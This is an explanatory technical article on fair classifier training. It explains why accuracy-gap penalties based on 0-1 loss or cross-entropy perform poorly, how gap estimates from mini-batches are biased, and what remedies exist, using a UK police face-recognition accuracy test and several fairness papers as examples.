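# Training classifiers to equalise accuracy across groups: why cross-entropy penalties fall short and how minimax training helps

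## What is an accuracy gap, and why can gradient descent not reduce it directly?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a loan application "will repay" or "will default", or a photograph "match" or "no match". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. But a classifier can be right far more often for some groups of people than for others, and its overall accuracy does not show this. A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age band, and the difference in accuracy between groups is called an accuracy gap.

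Developers can try to narrow an accuracy gap by adjusting a finished model's decisions or by changing how the model learns. One way to change the learning is to measure the gap during training and penalise it, but in practice the measurement is unreliable and the penalty provides no useful gradient for updating the model.

### A measured gap in police face search

British police forces use a face-recognition program, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, to search a national database of custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the program returns the stored photographs that resemble it most. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month over roughly 19 million images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of an independent test of the program that the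 Home Office commissioned.

The testers searched a database of about 180,000 photographs. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the person, which the program should have found. In 3,914 searches, it held none, so the program should have returned nobody. The program gives every candidate a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold that the operator sets. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 99.0% of the people who were in the database, with little difference between ethnic groups. When the person was not in the database, it wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (9.9% for Black women).

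Such an error puts at risk the person whose stored photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture and may become a potential suspect. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match. The National Physical Laboratory chose a threshold of 0.8 for its analysis and does not state which threshold police use, so these rates may not match those in daily police work. The Home Office accepts that at the police setting the program is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", and it has bought a replacement. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.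 The bias remained in November 2026, when the police inspectorate reported on the technology, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Measuring the gap: error rates and DCA

The 0-1 loss of a prediction is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a set of cases is the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy.

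It makes sense to compare groups within each true class, because a group's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the classifier's behaviour. At a threshold of 0.9, the police program returned no false matches but missed 13.1% of the Black subjects who were in the database. If nearly all searches for Black subjects were for people not in the database, their overall error rate would be close to zero, which would hide those misses.

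Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, do this with a measure called the difference of conditional accuracy, or DCA. Write $e_{a,y}$ for the error rate of group $a$ on cases whose true class is $y$, and $K$ for the number of classes. Then

$$\mathrm{DCA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \Delta_y, \qquad \Delta_y = \max_{a,a'} \left| e_{a,y} - e_{a',y} \right|.$$

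In words: within each class, take the difference between the worst-served and the best-served group, then average those differences over the classes. (The original formula uses accuracies in place of error rates, which gives the same differences.)

The police test supplies two classes and three groups. At a threshold of 0.8, if a search for someone in the database counts as right when the correct photograph is among the top two candidates, the error rates are these:

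| True class | Asian | Black | White | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the database | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| Not in the database | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.46 points |

DCA is (0.7 + 5.46) / 2, or about 3.1 percentage points.

DCA depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.9 the gap in false matches disappears, but the gap in misses grows to 11.0 points because the program finds 97.9% of Asian subjects and only 86.9% of Black subjects. DCA rises to 5.5. At 0.85 the two gaps are 2.4 and 0.6 points, and DCA falls to 1.5. An operator who can only move the threshold therefore trades one kind of unequal error for another. Training can change the scores themselves, which is one reason to include the gap in the training objective.

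DCA also depends on how finely the groups are divided. Splitting each of the three ethnic groups into women and men raises DCA at 0.8 from 3.1 to about 5.5, mostly because of the 9.9% false-match rate for Black women. Splitting groups can never lower DCA, since a group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts. DCA uses only the highest and lowest group rates in each class, so the false-match rate for Asian subjects could be anywhere between 0.04% and 5.5% without changing it.

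Two older criteria, both from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, are closely related to DCA. One of them, equalised odds, requires that the prediction does not depend on the group among people of the same true class. With two classes, this is the same as a DCA of zero, because every wrong prediction must be the other class, so equal accuracy on a class means equal rates of both predictions. With three or more classes, a DCA of zero no longer guarantees equalised odds. Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into "benign", "watch" and "urgent", and correctly labels 80% of benign lesions in each of two groups. If it labels the remaining benign lesions "watch" in one group and "urgent" in the other, the groups are still equal by DCA, but equalised odds fails.

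Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement for two classes, under which only the true positive rate, the share of real positives that the classifier identifies, must be equal across groups. The police program at 0.8 nearly meets it, with a gap of 0.7 points, although its false-match rate for Black subjects is more than a hundred times the rate for white subjects. Jung and colleagues describe a DCA of zero as a natural extension of equal opportunity to many classes, since it requires the true positive rate for each class to be equal across groups.

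### Why the error rate has no useful gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how fast the training objective would change as each parameter changes, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so each step uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data.

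The usual training objective is the average cross-entropy. For a single case, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Cross-entropy changes smoothly whenever the probability changes.

The 0-1 loss does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, because each decision is a step function of the model's score. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) writes the decision as 1 if the score exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. A small change in the parameters moves the score slightly, but the decision stays the same unless the score crosses the cut-off.

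A toy example with four people, all of whose true class is positive, shows how this affects an accuracy gap. The two people in group A have scores of 0.5 and 2.0, and the two in group B have scores of −1.2 and −0.3. The model adds its only adjustable parameter, $b$, to every score and predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

| Value of $b$ | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Average error rate | Gap |
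| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2.0 to −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| above 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at $b = 0$, where the model classifies everyone in group A correctly and everyone in group B incorrectly, the largest possible gap. Moving $b$ to 0.1 or −0.1 changes nothing in the table. The average error rate and the gap both have zero slope, so gradient descent on either leaves $b$ at 0. Cross-entropy on the same four people (with the usual logistic function turning scores into probabilities) has a slope of about −0.46, so a step of size 1 takes $b$ to 0.46, and the model then classifies one person in group B correctly.

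The same holds with more parameters. The space of possible parameter settings divides into regions where every prediction on the training data stays fixed, so every error rate is constant. At the borders between regions the error rates jump, and no gradient exists there. An accuracy gap is calculated by subtracting, comparing and averaging error rates, so it is also constant within each region. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) point out that any requirement on counts or proportions gives a piecewise constant function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based methods cannot be expected to succeed on it. Adding the requirement to the objective as a penalty does not help, because the penalty's gradient is also zero almost everywhere.

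The toy table also shows that the gap is zero both when $b$ is above 1.2, where everyone gets the right answer, and when $b$ is below −2.0, where everyone gets the wrong one. Because the gap is the same in both cases, any sensible objective must include a term for average performance as well.

### Why not aim at something smoother?

A classifier affects people through its decisions. A search either shows an officer a person's custody photograph or does not, and an applicant either gets an interview or does not. A definition of fairness that replaced error counts with something differentiable, such as the average probability that the model gives each group, would not measure these outcomes directly.

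Many other rules also depend on counts of decisions. Cotter and colleagues use the example of an "80% rule" that requires at least 80% of a classifier's positive predictions to fall on a minority population. The better-known version comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, which treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Both versions count positive decisions, regardless of how confident the model was in each one.

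A model can satisfy a smooth substitute for such a rule and still violate the rule itself. For example, a model might score ten applicants in each of two groups and select anyone who scores above 0.5. In the first group, all ten score 0.55. In the second, five score 0.95 and five score 0.15. The average score is 0.55 in both groups, so the model exactly meets a requirement of equal average scores, but it selects all ten applicants from the first group and only five from the second. The selection ratio is 50%, well short of the required 80%.

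### The penalised objective and its two obstacles

So the quantity to reduce is the gap in actual errors, and the obvious way to reduce it during training is to add it to the objective as a penalty (also called a regulariser), a term that makes unwanted behaviour costly:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathrm{DCA}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on case $i$, with input $x_i$ and true label $y_i$, and $n$ is the number of training cases. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much average performance the developer will give up for a smaller gap, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If the first term is the error rate, a model with an average error rate of 6% and a DCA of 2 points has a lower objective than one with 5% and 8 points when $\lambda$ exceeds one sixth.

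Jung and colleagues arrive at an objective of this form, except that their first term weights every combination of class and group equally. Their method, FairDRO, minimises it indirectly, and they give two reasons for not doing so directly.

One problem is that the 0-1 loss has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a differentiable surrogate has to replace it inside the penalty. The surrogate's gap must then closely follow the real accuracy gap for the penalty to work well. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also starts from the observation that a fairness objective made of discontinuous 0-1 losses does not suit gradient-based learning, and looks for replacements whose minimisers also solve the original problem. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* examines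 how far a surrogate can differ from the step function it replaces once training is over.

The other reason is statistical, and it would remain even if the 0-1 loss had a useful gradient. DCA is a property of the whole population, but each training step must estimate it from a mini-batch, often a few hundred cases or fewer, that has to cover every group within every class. Jung and colleagues warn that the estimate can vary widely from one small mini-batch to the next, particularly when there are many groups. Even a much larger sample can leave a sizeable error. The police test included 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, yet the false-match rate of 5.5% for Black subjects had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.5 points.

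## How wrong is a gap measured on a mini-batch?

A gap measured on a small sample can vary from one sample to the next, which is the problem Jung and colleagues warn about. It can also be biased, meaning that it is too high on average over many samples. Over thousands of small training steps, much of the variation cancels because overestimates in some batches offset underestimates in others, but the bias remains.

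A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of cases wrong in each of two groups, so the true gap is zero, and a sample contains one person from each group. The first group's observed error rate minus the second's is +1 in 16% of samples, −1 in another 16% and 0 in the rest, so it correctly averages zero. But the gap ignores the sign of the difference, so it equals 1 in 32% of samples and averages 32 percentage points. The average is too high because a gap can't be negative, so nothing offsets the samples where it is above zero.

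### The size of the bias

Take one true class and write $e_a$ for the true error rate of group $a$ and $\hat e_a$ for its error rate among $n$ sampled cases. Each $\hat e_a$ is right on average. The highest of the observed rates is always at least as high as the observed rate of the group that is truly worst served, so on average it is at least as high as that group's true rate. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed rate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate. Subtracting gives

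$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat e_a - \min_a \hat e_a\right] \;\ge\; \max_a e_a - \min_a e_a.$$

The two sides are equal only if the worst-served group comes out highest, and the best-served group lowest, in every sample (ties included).

The bias is easiest to calculate when all $m$ groups share the same true error rate $e$. Each observed rate then has a standard error of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. If $n$ is large enough for the observed rates to follow a normal distribution roughly, the average gap is

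$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed gap}] \approx c_m \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two groups, 1.69 for three, 2.06 for four, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. More groups therefore mean a larger false gap, even with the same number of cases in each group. A batch of fixed size also leaves fewer cases per group as the number of groups rises. Together, these effects make the false gap about six times as large with ten groups as with two.

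Real differences between groups reduce the bias. Suppose there are two groups with 32 cases each and error rates around 20%, so that the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 10 points. The average observed gap depends on the true gap as follows:

| True gap | Average observed gap |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 20.2 points |
| 10 points | 11.7 points |
| 5 points | 9.0 points |
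| 0 points | 8.0 points |

The mini-batch estimate of the gap is nearly right when accuracy differs greatly between groups and furthest off when it is equal. If training cut the true gap from 5 points to zero, the average estimate would fall by only one point.

### The false gap at FairDRO's batch sizes

Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO with batches of 128 on tabular data and photographs and batches of 24 on text. They drew each batch equally from every combination of class and group. The table below shows the average gap we would measure on such batches if every combination had a true error rate of 20%, making the true gap zero.

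| Dataset and task | Batch size | Classes × groups | Cases per combination | Average observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) | 128 | 2 × 2 | 32 | 8 points |
| UTKFace (age from a photograph) | 128 | 3 × 4 | 10.7 | 25 points |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 24 | 2 × 5 | 2.4 | 60 points |

For UTKFace, the standard error of each observed rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 10.7}$, or 12.2 points, and multiplying by 2.06 gives 25 points. For CivilComments, the standard error is 25.8 points, and multiplying by 2.33 gives 60 points.

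The normal approximation is crude for CivilComments, because a group with two comments in the batch can only have an error rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. An exact calculation for three groups of two comments and two groups of three gives an average gap of 53 points. The approximation works better for UTKFace, where the exact figure for 11 photographs per combination is 24 points. A more accurate model has a smaller false gap, but even at a true error rate of 5%, the UTKFace figure is about 12 points, still much larger than the police face-search program's DCA of 3.1 points at a threshold of 0.8.

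DCA averages the gaps over the classes, which reduces the variance but not the bias, since the average of three estimates that are each 25 points too high is also 25 points too high. On UTKFace, the DCA of a single batch would typically fall within about 6 points of 25. Bias is therefore the larger problem here, although Jung and colleagues mention only the variance.

### What the noise does to the gradient

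Suppose a developer replaces the 0-1 loss in the penalty with a differentiable loss and penalises the largest gap in each batch. Within one class, the gradient of that gap is

$$\nabla \hat L_{\text{high}} - \nabla \hat L_{\text{low}},$$

where $\hat L_{\text{high}}$ and $\hat L_{\text{low}}$ are the average losses of the groups that happen to have the highest and lowest loss in the batch. The penalty pushes the first loss down and the second up. The other groups contribute nothing to it, whatever their losses.

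In small batches, the penalty often acts on the wrong groups. Suppose four groups have true error rates of 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%, and a batch contains 11 cases from each. The penalty should compare the first group with the last. If the groups are chosen by their observed error rates, with ties broken at random, the right pair is chosen in the right order in about 17% of batches, compared with 8% if the groups are chosen at random.

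With two groups, there is only one pair to compare, but the penalty can still push in the wrong direction. In the example with 32 cases per group, a true gap of 10 points appears reversed in about 16% of batches. These batches partly cancel the others, reducing the average push towards equality to 68% of what it would be without noise. The penalty weakens further as the gap shrinks. At a true gap of 5 points, 31% of batches show the order reversed and the average push drops to 38%.

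The biased penalty can also reward a model for making more errors. When the groups have the same true error rate $e$, the average observed gap is proportional to $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so the model can lower it by moving $e$ away from one half, which makes its errors less variable. This is harmless when $e$ is below one half, because the model makes fewer errors, but it increases errors when $e$ is above one half, as it can be for a hard class early in training.

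A weighted sum of group losses, $\sum_a q_a \hat L_a$, has none of these problems if the weights $q_a$ are fixed before the batch is drawn. Under balanced sampling, each group's average loss in the batch is an unbiased estimate of its average loss in the training data. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the batch gradient is also unbiased, whatever the batch size. Batch estimates still vary, but their errors average out over many steps. For example, with equal weights and a 20% error rate, the average error rate estimated from a batch of 128 has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

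The largest gap is also a weighted sum, with a weight of +1 on the highest group, −1 on the lowest and 0 on the rest. But here the batch itself determines which group gets which weight. A group that looks bad partly by chance is more likely to get the +1, which creates the bias. A training method can avoid this by choosing the weights on different data from the batch it uses for each gradient step, or on much more data. FairDRO does this by computing every group's loss over the whole training set before it updates the weights.

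### Correcting the bias in a measured disparity

The same bias affects audits of finished models. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, repeating each setting 1,000 times. All six measures were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

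This can distort comparisons as well as single measurements. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model evaluated across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If people were spread evenly over the groups, the measured disparity would be larger across languages than across age groups, even if the true disparities were identical. A developer might then give up accuracy to remove a difference that does not exist.

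For one measure, the variance of the group rates, the bias has an exact formula. If $V$ is the variance of the true rates, $\hat V$ the variance of the observed rates and $\sigma_a$ the standard error for group $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = V + \frac{1}{m}\sum_a \sigma_a^2.$$

The extra term is the average sampling variance. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. The formula gives an average observed variance of 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, all of it due to sampling.

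Estimating the extra term and subtracting it corrects the bias. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different statistical problem, and in simulations by Lum and colleagues its values centred on the true variance. The estimate can be negative even though a variance cannot, so Lum and colleagues follow the common practice of replacing negative values with zero. This brings back some upward bias when the true variance is small.

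A common way to measure the uncertainty of the corrected estimate is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data with replacement, recalculates the estimate on each and uses the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval. Resampling adds a second round of sampling noise, so one correction is not enough. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" estimator that removes both rounds of noise. With 100 equal-sized groups whose true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, intervals that should contain the true variance 95% of the time did so 15% of the time without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with two. When the groups were identical, the double-corrected intervals contained the true variance of zero more than 99% of the time, while the uncorrected and once-corrected intervals never did.

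The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records, and compared groups by race and by age. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate for both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were consistent with no difference, although a real gap could also go undetected in groups this small.

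A training penalty could in principle use the same subtraction, but that would not fix the other fault. For the four groups with error rates of 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%, the true variance between groups is about 0.0017. At the UTKFace batch size, sampling noise adds about 0.015, nearly nine times as much. After the subtraction, the estimate is right on average, but its typical error in a single batch is about 0.013, or about eight times the true variance.

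### What happened when researchers varied the batch size

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, measured the bias directly for a related penalty, which compares groups by the average probability of a positive prediction, regardless of the true class. They took one unfair model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, divided its 39,133 test cases into batches and averaged the penalty over the batches, repeating this for a range of batch sizes.

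Small batches overestimated the penalty. With batches of about 1,024 cases or more, the average penalty closely matched the one computed on the whole test set. In very small batches, the penalty was mostly meaningless because some groups had no members in the batch. Buyl and colleagues chose a batch size of 4,096 for training "to be on the safe side".

A developer who wants to penalise DCA would probably need more than 1,024 cases per batch, for three reasons. DCA compares groups within each true class, which leaves fewer cases for each comparison. It counts errors, which are noisier than probabilities. The bias is also greatest when the true gap is small, and the experiment used an unfair model. Because the experiment averaged over all the batches, it shows when the bias becomes small but not how much the measured gap varies between batches of 1,024.

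*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making image classifiers fairer that includes a penalty on the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, computed on each batch. The researchers trained models at different batch sizes, and the table below shows the results for photographs of celebrities. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two true classes, and the last column shows the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

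| Task and groups | Batch size | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in positive predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling; men and women (57% / 43%) | 256 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 9.1 points |
| | 128 | 93.1% | 93.0% | 9.8 points |
| | 64 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 8.5 points |
| Big nose; younger and older (77% / 23%) | 256 | 83.4% | 71.5% | 22.9 points |
| | 128 | 82.0% | 70.7% | 12.3 points |
| | 64 | 81.5% | 71.3% | 14.8 points |

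Batch size made little difference when the groups were of similar size. With unequal groups, smaller batches reduced accuracy by up to two points and, unexpectedly, the gap as well. Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the predictions had moved closer to random guessing. But balanced accuracy barely changed, which does not fit that explanation well, since random guessing would bring it to 50%. Part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, since elsewhere in the paper a model trained for the same task with the best settings has a gap of 15.8 points instead of 22.9.

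These results do not show that small batches make a gap penalty fail, but they come from the easiest case, with only two groups and a penalty that does not treat the true classes separately. Even at a batch size of 64, the smaller age group would have about 15 members in each batch.

### Remedies and their limits

Balanced sampling ensures that every group appears in every batch. Without it, a group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 28% of random batches of 128, and from 79% of batches of 24. But balanced sampling does not remove the bias, since the false gaps of 25 and 60 points above occur even with it. It also draws the same few people from a small group repeatedly. The batches can then represent those people well and the rest of the group poorly, so a gap that training has closed may reappear on test data.

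Larger batches reduce the bias slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. For UTKFace at a 20% error rate, the false gap falls from 25 points at a batch size of 128 to 9 points at 1,024 and 4.5 at 4,096. Reducing it to one point would require a batch of about 81,000 photographs, roughly four times as many as the dataset contains. Buyl and colleagues could use batches of 4,096 because they trained small networks on tabular data, but large image and language models need far more memory per case.

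When memory is short, developers often use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the model. This is equivalent to using one large batch for an ordinary loss, but not for a gap penalty, because, as Tang and colleagues note, the program still computes the penalty separately on each small batch. Accumulating eight batches of 128 makes the update less variable, but the average false gap on UTKFace stays at 25 points, while a single batch of 1,024 would reduce it to 9. A developer could avoid this problem by processing the small batches twice, first to measure every group's loss over all of them and then to compute the gradient with the resulting weights, though this requires extra computation.

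Methods that enforce a fairness constraint exactly on every batch have the same weakness, because a constraint can hold on a batch of 128 cases and still fail on the population.

Another option is to keep a running average of each group's loss. Each step might combine 90% of the old average with 10% of the new batch's value. If the model stayed the same, this would cut the false gap on UTKFace from 25 points to about 6, and keeping 99% would cut it to below 2. But the model changes during training, so the average partly describes earlier versions of it. Keeping 99% makes the average depend mainly on the last hundred or so batches, which is most of a pass through UTKFace. The running average can also only be used to choose the group weights. The gradient must still come from the current batch, because the earlier losses were computed with parameters the model no longer has.

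A penalty on individual losses shows where such an average could help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, propose a method called VFair for cases where the developer does not know who belongs to which group. It penalises the standard deviation of the losses over all training cases, on the reasoning that if everyone has a similar loss, then so does every possible group. They show that the resulting gradient gives case $i$ the weight

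$$w_i = \lambda + \frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that case, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the losses, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of average performance. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, the batch again influences its own weights. Running averages would make them depend mostly on earlier batches. The problem is also milder from the start, because a batch of 128 supplies 128 losses for estimating two numbers, compared with about 11 for each combination of class and group on UTKFace. The price is a different target. Wang and colleagues found that VFair could make regression models, which predict a number, significantly fairer, but that it usually did not do so for classifiers.

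### Evidence that batch size matters little

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared fairness methods on seven image datasets and studied which ordinary training settings affect fairness. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) and the use of a pretrained model made a consistent difference. Batch size, weight decay and model depth had "weaker or inconsistent effects". The batch size result seems at first to contradict the concern about small batches.

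That study of settings gives developers little reason to expect a fairer model from changing the batch size alone. It did not test whether a gap penalty needs large batches, because it used ordinary training without such a penalty, where no noisy gap estimate enters the gradient.

The benchmark's results for GapReg, which directly penalises differences between groups, are more relevant. Compared with a well-tuned ordinary model, GapReg reduced the performance gap on five of the seven datasets, for example from 6.8 to 5.9 points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It increased the gap on the other two, from 4.3 to 6.3 points on Facet and from 0.9 to 1.9 on FairFace. A gap penalty can therefore help despite the noise. But Tan and colleagues compared only two groups on each dataset. With two groups, the bias is smallest and the penalty cannot fall on the wrong pair.

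## Why does cross-entropy work for average error but not for a gap?

Since the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, developers usually train on cross-entropy instead, and this works well for average error. Jung and colleagues also used cross-entropy in the penalty, replacing the gap between the groups' error rates with the gap between their average cross-entropies, and report that this performed poorly. Cross-entropy can be a poor guide to how many more errors a model makes for one group than for another, even though it is a good guide to how many errors the model makes overall.

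### Cross-entropy and the average error

With two classes, a model predicts whichever class it considers more probable. If the prediction is wrong, the model gave the true label a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing cross-entropy by ln 2 therefore gives a number that is at least 1 for a wrong prediction and at least 0 for a right one. Averaging over people gives an upper bound on the error rate $e$ in terms of the average cross-entropy $L$:

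$$e \le \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

The bound also holds with more classes, because a wrong prediction means the model gave some other label at least as much probability as the true one. A model with an average cross-entropy of 0.1 cannot have an error rate above 14.4%.

The bound is often loose. Suppose 70% of loan applicants with a certain record repay, and nothing in the record shows which ones. The best possible model gives "repay" a probability of 0.7. Its average cross-entropy is 0.611, so the upper bound on its error rate is 88%, although the actual rate is 30%.

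Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, explain why training on cross-entropy works anyway. They call a loss classification-calibrated if the lowest average loss achievable while predicting the less likely label is always strictly higher than the lowest achievable overall. In the loan example, a model that predicts "default" must give "repay" a probability of 0.5 or less, so its average cross-entropy is at least 0.693. The lowest achievable overall is 0.611, so minimising cross-entropy leads to the right decision, "repay".

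Bartlett and colleagues prove that for any loss with this property, a model that gets close to the lowest possible average loss also gets close to the lowest possible error rate. For cross-entropy, their theorem implies

$$e - e^* \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)},$$

where $e^*$ and $L^*$ are the lowest values that any classifier could achieve. If a model's cross-entropy is within 0.0002 of the minimum, its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the minimum. The guarantee is weaker for a model that is too simple to get near $L^*$, since the right-hand side then stays large however long training lasts.

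### Equal cross-entropy with unequal errors

These results do not carry over to a gap, because a gap is the difference between two groups' losses. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the average cross-entropies of two groups, then $L_A/\ln 2$ and $L_B/\ln 2$ are upper bounds on their error rates, but the difference between these bounds does not bound the difference between the error rates.

Suppose both groups have an average cross-entropy of 0.347. Each group's error rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.707 for everyone in one group, it makes no errors there. If it gives the true label a probability just under 0.5 for half of the other group and almost 1 for the rest, it gets half of that group wrong. The accuracy gap is then 50 percentage points, even though the cross-entropies are practically equal.

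The table shows some less extreme cases, with ten people in each group. The probabilities are those the model gave to the true label.

| Group | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Error rate | Average cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 at 0.05 | 9 at 0.95 | 10% | 0.346 |
| B | 3 at 0.40 | 7 at 0.90 | 30% | 0.349 |
| C | 2 at 0.40 | 8 at 0.95 | 20% | 0.224 |
| D | 2 at 0.40 | 8 at 0.60 | 20% | 0.592 |

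A model's cross-entropy gap between groups A and B is only 0.003, so a penalty on it would have almost no effect, even though the model makes three times as many errors for group B as for group A. The gap between groups C and D is 0.368, so the penalty would push the model to change, even though it makes the same number of errors for both groups.

Other surrogates have the same problem. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, studied the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, using each person's signed distance from the decision boundary as the surrogate. They give one example where the surrogate gap is zero but the real gap is 25 points, and another where the surrogate gap is 0.5 but the real gap is zero. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes more generally that every surrogate other than the step function introduces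 some discrepancy.

It is possible to construct a valid upper bound on a gap. The trick, which Zhang and colleagues use for positive predictions, is to rewrite the difference as a sum:

$$e_B - e_A = e_B + (1 - e_A) - 1.$$

The right-hand side adds group B's error rate to group A's accuracy, so an upper bound on each gives an upper bound on the gap. Cross-entropy can supply both bounds. If $p$ is the probability of the true label, $-\ln p/\ln 2$ is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, and with two classes $-\ln(1-p)/\ln 2$ is at least 1 whenever the prediction is right. But the resulting bound on the gap can be useless. For groups A and B it is 340 percentage points, although the real gap is 20 and no gap can exceed 100. Most of the excess comes from group A's nine confident, correct predictions, each of which counts as 4.3 instead of 1.

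A developer also has to limit the gap in the other direction, in case group A becomes the worse-served group. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can find its lowest point. Zhang and colleagues point out that using one surrogate for both limits makes the problem partly convex and partly concave, and that only heuristics for finding local optima exist for such problems. They instead use a convex surrogate for one limit and a concave one for the other, and derive how strict the surrogate limits must be to keep the real gap within a chosen range.

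### Lowering the penalty without correcting a decision

A cross-entropy penalty can also reward changes that help nobody. Suppose the model's one wrong prediction in group A initially gave the true label a probability of 0.40. Group A's average cross-entropy is 0.138, which is 0.211 lower than group B's. If the model lowers that probability to 0.05, it becomes more confident in its wrong prediction, and the cross-entropy gap falls by 99%. No decision changes, so the accuracy gap is still 20 points.

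Whether this change lowers the whole objective depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty. If the first term gives the two groups equal weight, the change raises average cross-entropy by 0.104 and lowers the gap by 0.208, so the objective falls whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

Gradient descent tends to produce this kind of change. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to a person's score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.60 for the misclassified person in group A and 0.05 for each of the nine others. A real model shares its parameters across people and cannot adjust one score freely, but when the penalty raises group A's loss, it still acts mostly on someone the model already gets wrong.

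A model can also reduce a penalty on the true accuracy gap by doing worse on the better-served group, but only by making new errors on that group, whose error rate cannot exceed 100%. The group's cross-entropy can rise without any new errors and has no upper limit.

Because cross-entropy is unbounded, a few confident errors can dominate a group's average. The single error in group A accounts for 87% of the group's total loss and outweighs all three of group B's errors combined. If the model had given that person's true label a probability of 0.001, group A's average would be 0.737, more than twice group B's. The penalty would then push group A's loss down and group B's up, even though group B has more errors. A single mislabelled case could have this effect. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* reports that unbounded surrogates tend to leave a larger discrepancy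 than bounded ones such as the sigmoid.

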